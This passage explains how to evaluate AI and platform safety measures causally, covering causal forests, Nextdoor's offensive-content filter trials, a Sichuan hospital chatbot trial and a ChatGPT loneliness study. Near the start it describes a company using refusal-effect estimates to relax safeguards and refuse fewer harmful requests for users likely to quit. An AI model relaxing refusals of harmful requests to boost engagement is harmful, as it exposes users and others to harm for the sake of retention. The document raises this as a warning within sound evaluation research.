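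An analyst using a forest can also mistake a difference between requests for a difference between users. Athey and colleagues show this with a simple model of loan appeals. In one version, concrete language has the same effect on every reader, but the effect depends on how concrete the appeal already is. Because the algorithm shows more concrete appeals to readers who like them, the estimated effects differ by type of reader even though all readers respond identically. The same could happen with refusals if experienced users send riskier prompts and receive blunter replies. The analyst would have to compare users who made similar requests and got similar refusals, which leaves even fewer conversations to analyze.

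A forest would not remove confounding that the histories fail to capture, and it could not estimate the effect of refusing prompts that the model never answers. If it were trained on whether users send another message, it would rank people by how likely a refusal is to make them leave. Kireyev warns that a company could use such measurements to increase engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests. A policy tree built on that ranking would relax the safeguards for the users most likely to quit, regardless of what they had asked for.

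## Nextdoor's offensive-content filters: when a null average may be the right answer

A filter on a social feed is easier to randomise than a chatbot's refusals, because the platform can switch it on for half its members and leave the other half's feed unchanged. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) point out that this still raises an ethical problem, because leaving some users unmoderated keeps up content that may harm others. The problem is smaller for posts that are offensive but break no rule, which many platforms hide or rank lower rather than delete.

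Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names and addresses, tested filters for offensive content in two trials of 100,000 members each. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that the filters reduced how much offensive content members saw, but members visited, read and posted about as much as before. Some members may have become more active and others less, leaving the average unchanged, as in the safer-mode example. It is at least as likely that the filters removed too little to change anyone's behaviour.

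### The filters, the enrolment and the toggle

Study 1 ran in the United States in 2022. A comment became eligible for filtering once a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a Nextdoor model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. When members opened a thread containing an eligible comment, Nextdoor enrolled them and randomly assigned them to see the thread with or without such comments. The study therefore excluded people who would never have encountered the filter.

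Members with the filter could use a switch on each post to change the view from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments", but they did so in under 1% of the instances in which it appeared. Assignment and treatment are therefore almost the same, and there is no need to divide the estimated effect by take-up. However, because the 1% is a share of instances rather than people, a few members could have switched the filter off every time without changing the figure much, and they may be the ones who care most about reading the arguments.

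Study 2 began in November 2023 and covered English-language members in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia. Its filter used Google's Perspective API, a model that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, to rate posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, without waiting for reports. The newsfeed hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. Nextdoor enrolled people who visited any part of the site during a five-day window, so the sample included many who rarely used it.

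| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period after enrolment | 30 days | 60 days |
| Offensive posts viewed per member, without and with the filter | not filtered | 0.085 and 0.004 |
| Offensive comments viewed per member, without and with the filter | 2.35 and 2.07 | 0.237 and 0.071 |
| Reduction | 12% | 95% for posts, 70% for comments |
| Offensive views removed per member | 0.28 | 0.25 |

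Grüning and Katsaros present Study 2 as the much stronger test, because the reduction rose from 12% to 95%. In views per member, though, it was no stronger. Each filter spared the average member about a quarter of one offensive view, and Study 2 took twice as long to do it. The two counts use different definitions of "offensive", so the comparison is rough. (An appendix describes one Study 2 measure as a daily figure, but the same table gives an average of 12 sessions per member, which only makes sense as a total for the period.)

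### Comparing changes instead of levels

The main analysis is a two-way mixed ANOVA, a test that separates the effect of the group from the effect of time. With two groups and two periods, the part that matters comes down to a subtraction:

effect = (after − before, with the filter) − (after − before, without it).

Comments in Study 2 show why the "before" figures are needed. Members with the filter wrote 0.358 comments each before it existed and 0.354 after enrolment, while members without it wrote 0.462 and then 0.467. The difference between the two changes is only −0.009 comments (p = 0.65). Comparing only the "after" figures would make it look as if the filter had reduced comments by 24%, because a few prolific writers had landed in the control group by chance.

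Study 1 found no significant effect on any of its 11 measures apart from offensive views. The estimate for visits is precise. Members averaged about 25 sessions in the 30 days, and the published test statistic implies an effect of −0.14 sessions, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to +0.11. Any average drop in visits due to the filter was therefore at most about 1.5%.

The paper's abstract reports no significant effects on Study 2's 13 further measures, but the results section reports one. The average toxicity of the comments that members viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it (p = 0.005). That p-value is slightly above the threshold of about 0.004 that a strict correction for 13 tests would require. The result is also weak evidence that members changed their behaviour, because removing the most toxic comments from a feed lowers the average toxicity of the rest even if members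 read exactly as they did before.

The null result on offensive writing is much less precise than the one on visits. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that their trials could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. For visits in Study 1, that is about 3% of the average. For offensive comments it is more than half of the average, because very few members write any and the standard deviation is therefore much larger than the average. In Study 1, the 50,000 control members wrote about 600 offensive comments in 30 days, and the 50,000 with the filter wrote about 650. A simple comparison of those totals is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of two-fifths. In Study 2, each group wrote about 100 offensive comments.

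The paper also reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Most are around 0.1, which favours no effect. To save computing time, Grüning and Katsaros calculated them on random subsamples of 1,000 members. In Study 2, the same procedure gave 0.099 for views of offensive comments, which the filter had cut by 70%. Because the procedure missed such a large change, its results don't strengthen the case for the other nulls.

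### How unaffected members dilute an effect

If a filter affects only some members, the average effect is

average effect = share affected × effect on those affected.

In Study 1, 81,769 of the 100,000 members had posted nothing in the 30 days before enrolment. Suppose the filter doesn't change how often they visit, but the other 18,231 have one fewer session per month because they see fewer posts they want to argue with. The average effect is then 0.18 × (−1) = −0.18 sessions. That is well inside the interval above, so the trial's average can't rule out this pattern.

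An analysis of the writers alone could probably detect the effect. The standard error for the whole sample is about 0.13 sessions, so an effect of −0.18 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Among the writers, the standard error rises to about 0.29, assuming their visits vary as much as everyone else's, but the effect is a full session, or 3.4 standard errors.

Dilution matters less when the outcome is how much members write. Members who write nothing add zeros to both groups and hardly any noise, so excluding them would barely make the estimate more precise.

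Members who saw no offensive content are the bigger problem in Study 2, because including them in the average dilutes any effect on the others. Of the 40,000 whose histories Grüning and Katsaros examined, 37,172 had seen none in the previous 30 days. The 95% interval for the average effect on visits extends down to a loss of 0.31 per member over 60 days. If the whole effect fell on the 7% who had seen some, they could have lost more than four visits each, and the average would still be within that interval.

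A large enough trial would detect a diluted effect, because the average is small but not zero, though it would not detect effects that cancel out.

### What the preset bins found

Grüning and Katsaros looked for differences between members by sorting them in three separate ways, based on their behaviour in the 30 days before enrolment.

| | Study 1 (100,000 members) | Study 2 (40,000 members) |
| --- | --- | --- |
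| Visits | up to 10 days: 56,514; 11–20 days: 20,822; 21–30 days: 22,664 | none: 27,542; 1–9 visits: 6,980; 10 or more: 5,478 |
| Posts or comments written | none: 81,769; some: 18,231 | none: 37,311; some: 2,689 |
| Offensive content seen | none: 58,866; some: 41,134 | none: 37,172; some: 2,828 |

Study 1 found no significant difference between bins in the filter's effect on any measure. Taken literally, "any measure" includes views of offensive comments, which is odd because a filter should remove more from people who run into more. Either the filter happened to remove similar numbers in both bins or the test is less sensitive than it looks.

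For Study 2 they ran the main analysis separately in each of the seven bins. The average toxicity of comments viewed fell slightly in four bins, and the average toxicity of posts viewed fell slightly among the most frequent visitors. How often members visited and how much they read and wrote did not change in any bin. Only 2,828 people were in the bin that had seen offensive content, so the margin of error for visits there is at least 1.3 sessions either way, and probably much wider because heavy users' visits vary more.

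This is decent evidence against the hypothetical loss of one visit per writer in Study 1, which the test on 18,231 writers had a good chance of detecting. It is weaker evidence against effects in smaller groups. The "some" bin for writing combines people who once asked about a lost cat with people who insult their neighbours every day, so an effect on the daily insulters would again be diluted by the others.

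The bins also divide users by only one trait at a time. If the filter matters only to frequent visitors who write a lot and regularly see offensive replies, each of the three splits mixes them with many other people. None of the splits is by length of membership, although Grüning and Katsaros suggest that newcomers may be more sensitive because they are not yet used to the tone. Opposite reactions can also cancel within a bin, as they can in the whole sample.

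In other settings, users' reactions can differ widely. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) followed nearly 34,000 Reddit users after a mass ban of communities. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic overall, but a subset became 70% more toxic. However, the ban was not randomised, and some people's toxicity rises in any period.

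### What a causal forest could add

A causal forest could use all of this information together. The public data from both trials include daily records of each member's behaviour before enrolment. An analyst could use these records to build dozens of characteristics, such as how much a member reads for each comment written, whether their visits were already declining, and how often other members reported their posts.

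The analyst could train the forest on half of Study 1 and check its predictions on the other half. In that second half, the tenth of members predicted to react most would number about 5,000. The standard error of their estimated effect would be roughly 0.56 sessions, so the effect would have to exceed one session a month to be distinguishable from noise. Any groups that passed this check could then be tested in Study 2, which would be a harder test because the filter and the population were different.

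The prospects are worse for offensive writing. Five thousand typical members wrote about 60 offensive comments in a month, too few for any method to estimate much. The forest would need to identify the few people who write most of these comments, and even then a handful of individuals could determine the result.

A forest also predicts different effects for different people even when the true effect is zero for everyone, because it fits some of the noise. An analyst who ran one for each of a dozen outcomes would almost certainly find some group that seemed to be harmed. Without the check on fresh data, that finding would be weaker evidence than the null result from the preset bins.

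### Using assignment to study exposure

The trials estimate what the filter does. A researcher may instead want to know what seeing an offensive comment does, and can use random assignment as an instrument for it. The calculation has the same form as the complier effect, with a number of views in place of a yes-or-no choice. In Study 1, relative to the change in the control group, the filter changed views of offensive comments by −0.33 per member and sessions by −0.14. Dividing gives

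−0.14 / −0.33 ≈ 0.4 sessions per offensive comment seen.

By this estimate, each offensive comment would bring a member back 0.4 more times per month. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +1.2, so the true effect may well be zero.

This instrument is strong by the usual standard, with an F-statistic of about 102 for its effect on views against a rule-of-thumb minimum of 10, but that is because the sample is enormous. In practice it is weak. It shifts exposure by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, and dividing by 0.33 to get the effect per view triples both the noise and any bias. If every offensive view has the same effect on visits, removing all 2.35 of them would change visits by between −2.7 and +0.8 per month. So although the data rule out a loss of more than 1.5% of visits from this filter, they can't rule out an 11% loss from a filter that caught everything.

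The 95% reduction in Study 2 doesn't solve this. Members saw so little offensive content to begin with that the standard error per view is even larger, about 0.48 sessions compared with 0.38 in Study 1. The instrument is also less credible than in Study 1, because Nextdoor suppressed notifications about filtered posts. A member who gets fewer notifications may visit less for that reason alone, which would violate the exclusion assumption.

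The comment views that Study 1 prevented were also unusual. A comment stayed visible until someone reported it, so the filter mostly changed what late arrivals saw. We can infer little from the estimate about people who join an argument while it is still going on.

### Why a much smaller experiment found effects

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found several changes in behaviour with only 742 participants. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic text from a random half or so of them, without telling them. This reduced the average toxicity on their screens by 73%. They spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, and their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. They also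 spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites where the extension hid nothing, an increase of 22%.

The most obvious difference from Nextdoor is the amount of content hidden. With a threshold of 0.3, the extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms would otherwise have shown, while the Nextdoor filters removed roughly one item in a thousand. The extension's participants were also heavy users, averaging 57 minutes a day on the three platforms, whereas about 69% of the Study 2 members in the subgroup analysis had not opened Nextdoor in the month before enrolment.

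The studies also used different outcomes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured the average toxicity of what people posted, which can capture a shift from rude to curt. Grüning and Katsaros counted posts and comments above a cut-off, so their count would miss most of such a shift.

The extension study also shows that a preset split can detect differences in effects when they exist. Its registered plan divided participants at the median of how much toxic content they had seen during the first two weeks. Engagement and the toxicity of participants' own posts both fell significantly more in the more exposed half.

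Kalra (2025) changed the feed even more drastically, in a trial of 8 million users on a TikTok-like platform in India. Replacing the ranking algorithm with random posts lowered exposure to toxic content by 27% and usage by 35%. Random posts are presumably duller as well as less toxic, so the drop in usage can't be used to predict the effect of a filter. The trial does show that people respond when their feeds change enough.

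### Harm that activity data would miss

Visits and posts can stay the same while people feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic content on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and asked 664 participants about symptoms of anxiety and depression. Symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect.

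The estimated harm varied widely around the average. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.01 for people who mainly used Reddit, and it grew with the share of a person's feed that came from peers instead of public figures and institutions. Participants with the filter also reported more loneliness. The team's explanation is that people learn what those around them are talking about even from hostile posts. If so, it would be a mistake to assume that filtering is harmless on a network of neighbours.

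That analysis included fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although attrition was similar with and without the filter. The dose was again far larger than Nextdoor's. The result is a reason to add a short well-being survey to the next trial, which would fill a gap that Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge.

### The case that there is nothing to find

For the outcomes Nextdoor measured, the simplest explanation is that the true effect was close to zero for nearly everyone. A member who reads several hundred posts and comments a month is unlikely to notice that, on average, one is missing every four months. Authors whose comments the filter hides aren't told, so they have no new reason to write differently. According to Grüning and Katsaros, the Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues similarly found that removing a comment and notifying its author made the author less likely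 to post similar ones, while silently filtering a comment had no significant effect.

A null result can also occur without dilution. The chatbot trial in *Taming Toxic Talk* recruited only Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed, so the chatbot was meant to change every participant's behaviour. Still, none of the outcome measures changed significantly over the following four weeks. The 893 participants were about 12% of those invited, and the trial provides no evidence about the other 88%.

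The researchers tested whether opposite reactions had cancelled out by comparing participants who had reflective or hostile conversations with those who did not. They found no meaningful difference in later behaviour and concluded that differing effects were probably not the main explanation. The comparison can't establish that, because the quality of a conversation is only known after treatment, and people who had been more toxic before the study had more hostile conversations, so the groups differed from the start. A sounder test would split everyone, including the control group, by toxicity before the invitation and compare the chatbot's effect across those groups.

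The evidence supports keeping filters like these if Nextdoor's concern is that they reduce visits. It doesn't show what would happen to offensive writing if every member had the filter. The trials randomised readers, so an author in the test group kept almost the whole audience, because control members and everyone outside the trial still saw the author's comments. A causal forest can't estimate the effect of losing that audience from data in which no author lost it. Members interact only with people who live nearby, so Nextdoor could measure the effect by turning the filter on for all members in randomly chosen neighbourhoods.

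## Two chatbot trials in which assignment and use came apart

Nextdoor's members almost never switched the filter off, so assigning it and using it were nearly the same. People usually decide for themselves, however, whether to open a chatbot and how long to use it. In one trial, a Chinese hospital gave randomly chosen patients access to a medical chatbot, which most of them ignored. In another, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT, but the result that attracted attention was about how much people used it, which they chose themselves.

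Neither trial isolated a safety measure. Both raise problems that an operator will meet when it can only invite people to use one.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

The trial in *Directional AI Advice* ran from June 2 to July 3, 2025, at a public hospital in Sichuan. Patients in the treatment group received a link to the chatbot when they booked an appointment online, and the hospital sent a separate message urging them to use it before the visit. The chatbot asked about symptoms and gave general medical information.

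The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the 179 physicians to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. They then gave chatbot access to a random half of the appointments with exposed physicians.

| Group | Chatbot access | Physician also sees patients with access | Completed visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | yes | yes | 5,828 |
| Control | no | yes | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | no | no | 6,010 |

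Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 treatment visits, a take-up rate of 17.1%. Take-up fell by about six percentage points for every ten years of age and was higher among men, people in formal employment and first-time visitors. Comparing users with non-users would therefore largely mean comparing younger, working patients with older ones.

The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them, but it attached a warning to about 70% of its mentions of general medication and about 90% of its mentions of Traditional Chinese Medicine. The paper attributes this difference to guardrails that protect developers from liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a bad drug recommendation than over an unnecessary scan.

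### From 2.7 points to 16.1

What happened at the visits followed the same direction. In the table, the 95% intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average rate | Effect of the offer, points | Complier effect, points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −26.7 (−34.0 to −19.4) |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 (−21.1 to −4.7) |
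| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 (−16.2 to −1.6) |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 (+7.1 to +25.1) |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7.0 (−14.8 to +0.8) |

The complier effects are larger because the calculation divides by take-up. An increase of 2.7 points across 5,828 visits is about 157 extra visits with a test. If the offer mattered only through use, all 157 must come from the 998 visits before which patients used the chatbot, or about 16 in every 100. (The published 16.1 also adjusts for patient characteristics and the physician.)

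Dividing increases the standard error by the same factor as the effect, so it adds no evidence. The 1.2-point fall in return visits is only marginally significant as an effect of the offer, and so is the 7-point fall as a complier effect. The fall was no longer significant even at the 10% level when the researchers allowed for similarities between visits to the same physician. Fewer returns would not necessarily mean better health, since patients may just have felt less need to come back.

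The 2.7-point increase in testing is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to send everyone the link. The 16.1-point increase is for patients who used the chatbot because they got the link. *Directional AI Advice* suggests that effects of this size could substantially change healthcare use if adoption became widespread. That would require the older patients who ignored the link to respond like the younger ones who opened it, and the trial provides no evidence that they would.

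The trial also cannot separate the effect of the guardrails from that of the rest of the chatbot, because patients got either a cautious chatbot or none. The researchers sent the same opening messages to six other models, which recommended the drug without any caution in 10% to 56% of medication mentions, depending on the model, so less cautious versions exist. Randomising patients between a cautious version and a less cautious one would measure the effect of the caution.

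The offer's effect also varied by physician. It raised testing by 9.4 points among physicians who called patients' outside medical knowledge "very helpful" and by 0.7 points among the rest. If take-up was the same in both groups, the complier effect for the first group was about 55 points, which is hard to believe when only about a fifth of control visits involved a test. The researchers also measured physicians' views after the experiment, when a month of well-prepared patients might already have changed some of them. Splitting physicians by their earlier prescribing records avoids this problem. The offer reduced prescriptions of Traditional Chinese Medicine by 2.8 points among physicians who had prescribed it more than their department's median, and by 0.5 points among the others.

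### What the unexposed physicians reveal

A chatbot could affect patients who never received the link. A physician whose patients ask for tests throughout June might start ordering more tests for everyone. Testing would then rise in the control group too, and comparing the treatment and control groups would miss that part of the effect.

The unexposed physicians provide a comparison free of this influence. Neither their patients nor the control patients had access, and the two groups differ only in whether their physicians also saw patients who did. About 21% to 22% of visits in both groups involved a test, and the researchers found no significant difference in any clinical outcome. The gap between exposed and unexposed physicians closed as soon as the experiment ended, which also suggests that physicians had not changed their habits.

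This is reassuring about low exposure, since only about one in twelve of the exposed physicians' 11,666 visits involved a patient who had used the chatbot. The comparison is fairly imprecise. Even if all visits were independent, the margin of error for the difference in testing would be about 1.5 points, more than half the effect of the offer. It is probably wider, because the researchers randomised physicians, whose habits differ. A rollout in which half of all patients arrived with AI advice could still change how physicians practise.

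Without knowing about the experiment, physicians in the exposed group guessed that 25.2% of their patients had used AI tools before the visit, and those in the unexposed group guessed 16.2%. This 9-point gap is close to the true 8.6-point difference in use of the hospital's chatbot. The guesses are rough, but they suggest that some patients without the link consulted other AI tools. If so, the complier effect compares the hospital's chatbot with whatever patients would otherwise have done, including asking a different chatbot.

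Data from the unexposed physicians cannot reveal an effect that patients carry from one visit to the next. The researchers randomised appointments, so the same patient could have access for one visit and be in the control group for another. If the advice had a lasting effect, some control visits involved patients it was still influencing. There is weak evidence of such an effect. From October to December, patients who had been in the treatment group at their first visit were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test at each later visit.

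Restricting the main analysis to first visits raises the effect on testing from 2.7 to 3.6 points, as one would expect if repeat visits had diluted it. But it also lowers the effect on prescriptions from 4.6 to 3.7 points, and first visits involve more testing anyway, so the comparison is only weak evidence of dilution.

Spillovers could easily affect the trial of a safety measure. Suppose the safer mode from the first section sends so many invited users to a helpline that uninvited callers can't get through. Help-seeking would fall in the control group, and the mode would look better than it is. The trial could first randomise regions with separate helplines, then randomise users within some of those regions. This would reveal the congestion, just as the unexposed physicians could have revealed a change in practice.

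The right unit to randomise depends on what people divide their attention between. In the Alibaba trial reported in *Generative AI in Action*, customer-service staff handled several chats at once, and the company randomised staff rather than chats. Using the AI assistant in a chat made the best performers spend more time away from that chat. If Alibaba had randomised individual chats, some of that time might have gone to control chats, making the assistant look worse. Averages can also mislead. Customer ratings improved on average but fell for the top fifth of staff, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days.

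### The four-week ChatGPT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. The assignments varied the mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The outcomes were loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use.

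The current abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but consistently worse outcomes among people who voluntarily used the chatbot more, regardless of condition.

The researchers did not assign heavy use, so the second finding does not show a dose effect, in which each extra hour makes people worse off. The headline of Gizmodo's *Lonely people are even sadder after using chatbots, research finds* suggests one, but the article notes that the heavy users who felt lonelier had tended to feel alone before they started. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes the trial as a way to gain causal insight into platform features and "types of usage". That is true only of the types the researchers assigned, such as personal conversations.

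The abstract of the paper's first version, released in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that voice chatbots at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. The current abstract no longer reports any benefit from voice. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), also linked voice to better well-being "when controlling for usage duration".

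### How self-selected use imitates a dose effect

A trial can appear to show that heavy use harms people and that voice helps at a given level of use, even when neither is true. In an invented example, half the participants are going through a lonely month and half are not. Lonely people talk to the chatbot more, and everyone talks longer by voice than by text. The chatbot doesn't affect loneliness, which the researchers measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

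| | Minutes a day, text | Minutes a day, voice | Loneliness at the end, either mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely half | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Other half | 5 | 20 | 40 |

The average is 50 in both modes, so the randomised comparison correctly finds no effect. Within each mode, the heavier users are 20 points lonelier, which makes heavier use look harmful. Suppose an analyst "controls for usage" by comparing people who used the chatbot for 20 minutes a day. These are the lonely people in the text group, who score 60, and the less lonely people in the voice group, who score 40, so voice appears to reduce loneliness by 20 points.

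The mistake is to adjust for something that happens after assignment. Random assignment makes the voice and text groups similar overall, but people in the two groups who used ChatGPT for the same number of minutes may still differ. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would help, and Phang and colleagues report that people who started out lonely tended to end up worse off. But it would not account for a breakup in the second week that led someone to talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier.

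There is some evidence that loneliness comes before chatbot use. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month survey of 2,149 adults by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. People who felt more emotionally isolated reported more social use of chatbots four months later. More use was also followed by more isolation, so the influence may run both ways. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, only the first pattern remained. They call the analysis exploratory, and a survey cannot rule out that something else caused both.

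The direction of causation matters for choosing a safety measure. A daily time limit could help if long conversations cause loneliness, but if they are a symptom of it, the limit would take something away from lonely people without making them less lonely. A company could test whether a limit helps by randomly assigning it to some users.

### When assignment could stand in for use

In principle, an analyst could still use random assignment to estimate the effect of use. If people assigned to voice talked longer than people assigned to text, the analyst could divide the difference in loneliness by the difference in minutes, as the hospital researchers divided by take-up. The result would be the average effect of an extra minute, giving the most weight to people whose use changed most because of their assignment.

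This requires the assigned mode to affect loneliness only through minutes of use, which is very unlikely. A voice may comfort or irritate people regardless of how long they listen, and a personal conversation differs from a non-personal one of the same length. Fang and colleagues report that the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions, so assignment changed what was said and possibly how long people talked.

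Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* why even the content of a conversation is hard to study through random assignment. They imagine researchers assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the exchange down while the troll escalates it, so the rudeness each person experiences depends partly on who they are, even though the assignment is random. Similarly, a trial of a safer mode can measure the effect of switching the mode on, but users who get redirected to human help differ from users who never trigger the redirection.

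If the analyst still assumed that the modes affected outcomes only through minutes of use, and the modes did change those minutes, finding no significant differences between modes would be weak evidence against a dose effect. With about 327 people in each mode, the standard error of a difference between two modes is roughly 0.08 standard deviations before any adjustment for starting scores. If voice added two minutes a day, the standard error for the effect of ten extra minutes would be about 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could miss a large harm.

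A better instrument would change the amount of use and as little else as possible. Researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and randomly ask some people to use it for 5 minutes a day and others for 20. Even then, being asked to talk for 20 minutes could feel like a chore and affect people's mood directly.

Every participant in the four-week trial had a chatbot, so that trial could not compare use with no use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) made that comparison in a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But with only about 90 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly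 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Assigned exposure can also do measurable harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a trial that compared AI designed to seek a relationship with AI designed to avoid one. For every 23 people exposed to the relationship-seeking version, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. The evidence for this figure is moderate (p = 0.025, one-sided), but it is free of self-selection because the researchers assigned the versions. The figure also measures an effect of the chatbot's design, which a company can change, whereas a correlation with heavy use mostly identifies people who may need help.

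### When the invitation acts as a warning

In the hospital trial, 83% of treatment visits involved patients who received a link and an encouraging message but didn't use the chatbot. The complier effect estimate depends on the assumption that the messages changed nothing for these patients. If the messages themselves raised testing by one point among all treatment patients, perhaps by prompting them to prepare questions, only 1.7 of the 2.7 points would be due to chatbot use, and the complier effect would be about 10 points instead of 16.

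One of the hospital's results may reflect either a direct effect of this kind or a problem with the data. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of treatment patients said they intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with 90% in the other two groups. If the whole difference came from the 17.1% who used the chatbot, using it must have lowered the share of them who intended to comply by 32 points. That seems too large an effect for a chatbot that constantly told patients to follow their physician's recommendations.

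The invitation itself may have led some patients to rely less on their physician, but it is at least as likely that chatbot users were overrepresented in the survey. Patients responded after only 11% of treatment visits, compared with nearly 14% in the other groups, and the treatment group's survey included extra questions about the chatbot. The records show no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

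The risk is greater for a safety measure because the offer often includes a message about danger. Some users may call a helpline because the message reminded them of it, and others may stop discussing their problems with the service altogether.

The size of the error is

error in the complier effect = direct effect of the invitation / take-up.

In Group A of the safer-mode example, take-up is 30% and the mode raises help-seeking by 10 points among compliers. If the invitation itself lowered everyone's help-seeking by one point, the estimate would fall to about 7 points. At a take-up of 5%, it would fall to −10, and a helpful mode would appear harmful. Recruiting more users would not correct this error.

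The data allow a partial check. An offer that works only through use of the measure should have almost no effect in a group where almost nobody uses the measure. If take-up declines steadily with age, the hospital's figures imply that only about 2% of patients aged 70 use it. If the offer clearly changed their visits, the messages would probably be responsible. A cleaner check would add a third group that receives the same warning without the switch. Comparing this group with users who get no message would show the effect of the warning.

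The effect of the offer still correctly describes what happens when a service sends the invitation, whether people respond to the safety measure or to the message itself.

### People who do the opposite

Patients without a link couldn't use the hospital's chatbot, so the trial had no defiers. Defiers are possible when everyone can already use a safety setting and the company only promotes it.

With an amount of use instead of a yes-or-no choice, people can move in opposite directions more easily. A voice mode may lead someone who lives alone to talk longer, and someone in a shared office to talk less. Suppose that voice adds 10 minutes a day for 70% of people and removes 10 minutes for the other 30%, so the average rises by 4 minutes. Each minute raises loneliness by 0.1 points in the first group and by 0.5 points in the second. The change in average loneliness is

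0.7 × 10 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 = −0.8 points.

Dividing by 4 minutes gives −0.2 points per minute. The analyst would conclude that talking to the chatbot makes people less lonely, although in this example it makes everyone lonelier.

An analyst can look for groups in which the offer reduces use, since any such group must contain people whom the offer deters from use. Finding no such group does not prove that the offer deters no one, because the people it deters may be a minority in every group.

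### Group A with a take-up of 5%

Even if the invitation works only through use and nobody defies it, subgroup estimates can be nearly useless when few people accept. Suppose only 5% of Group A, instead of 30%, switch the safer mode on when invited, and nothing else changes. The mode still raises help-seeking by 10 points among the compliers, and Group A still has 4,000 invited and 4,000 uninvited users.

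| Group A | Take-up 30% | Take-up 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who switch the mode on | 1,200 | 200 |
| Effect of the offer, points | +3 | +0.5 |
| Standard error of that effect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Complier effect, points | +10 | +10 |
| Standard error of the complier effect | 3.2 | 19 |
| Typical 95% interval | +4 to +16 | −28 to +48 |

As before, the standard errors are based on the assumption that about a quarter of users would seek help anyway. At 5% take-up, the data would be compatible with a mode that helps half of those who use it and with one that deters more than a quarter of them from seeking help. Restoring the original precision would take 36 times as many users, or 288,000 in Group A instead of 8,000, because the required sample grows with the square of the fall in take-up.

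As with Nextdoor's filter, the usual test would not flag the instrument as weak. With 200 users among the invited and none among the uninvited, the F-statistic is about 210, far above the customary minimum of 10. A high value means that the standard formulas are probably reliable, but the interval they give here is still very wide.

The averages for all users also change, although the mode affects each complier group as before. The effect of the offer falls from 0 to −2 points because Group A's gain no longer offsets Group B's loss. Overall take-up falls to 16%, and the LATE becomes −2 / 0.16 = −12.5. The population-weighted average of the two conditional complier effects is still +4, but its 95% interval runs from about −26 to +34 because Group A's unstable estimate has four-fifths of the weight.

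The problem becomes severe when an analyst divides people into many small groups. If a group has 100 invited and 100 uninvited people and take-up is 5%, the analyst expects five people to take up the offer but could easily see two or nine. The standard error of the effect of the offer is about 6 points. Dividing by 0.05 to get the effect of use raises it to more than 120, for an outcome that cannot change by more than 100. If only two people take up the offer, the analyst divides by 0.02 instead, and the estimate becomes even more extreme. An analyst searching for the people a measure harms most could then simply find the groups in which few people used it.

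A table of subgroup results should therefore show take-up and the effect of the offer beside each complier effect. In the example, the effect of the offer would be +0.5 in Group A, with a margin of about 2 points, and −12 in Group B, with a margin of about 4. Without needing to know the complier effect in Group A, a service deciding whom to invite would learn that it should leave out Group B and that inviting Group A makes little difference.

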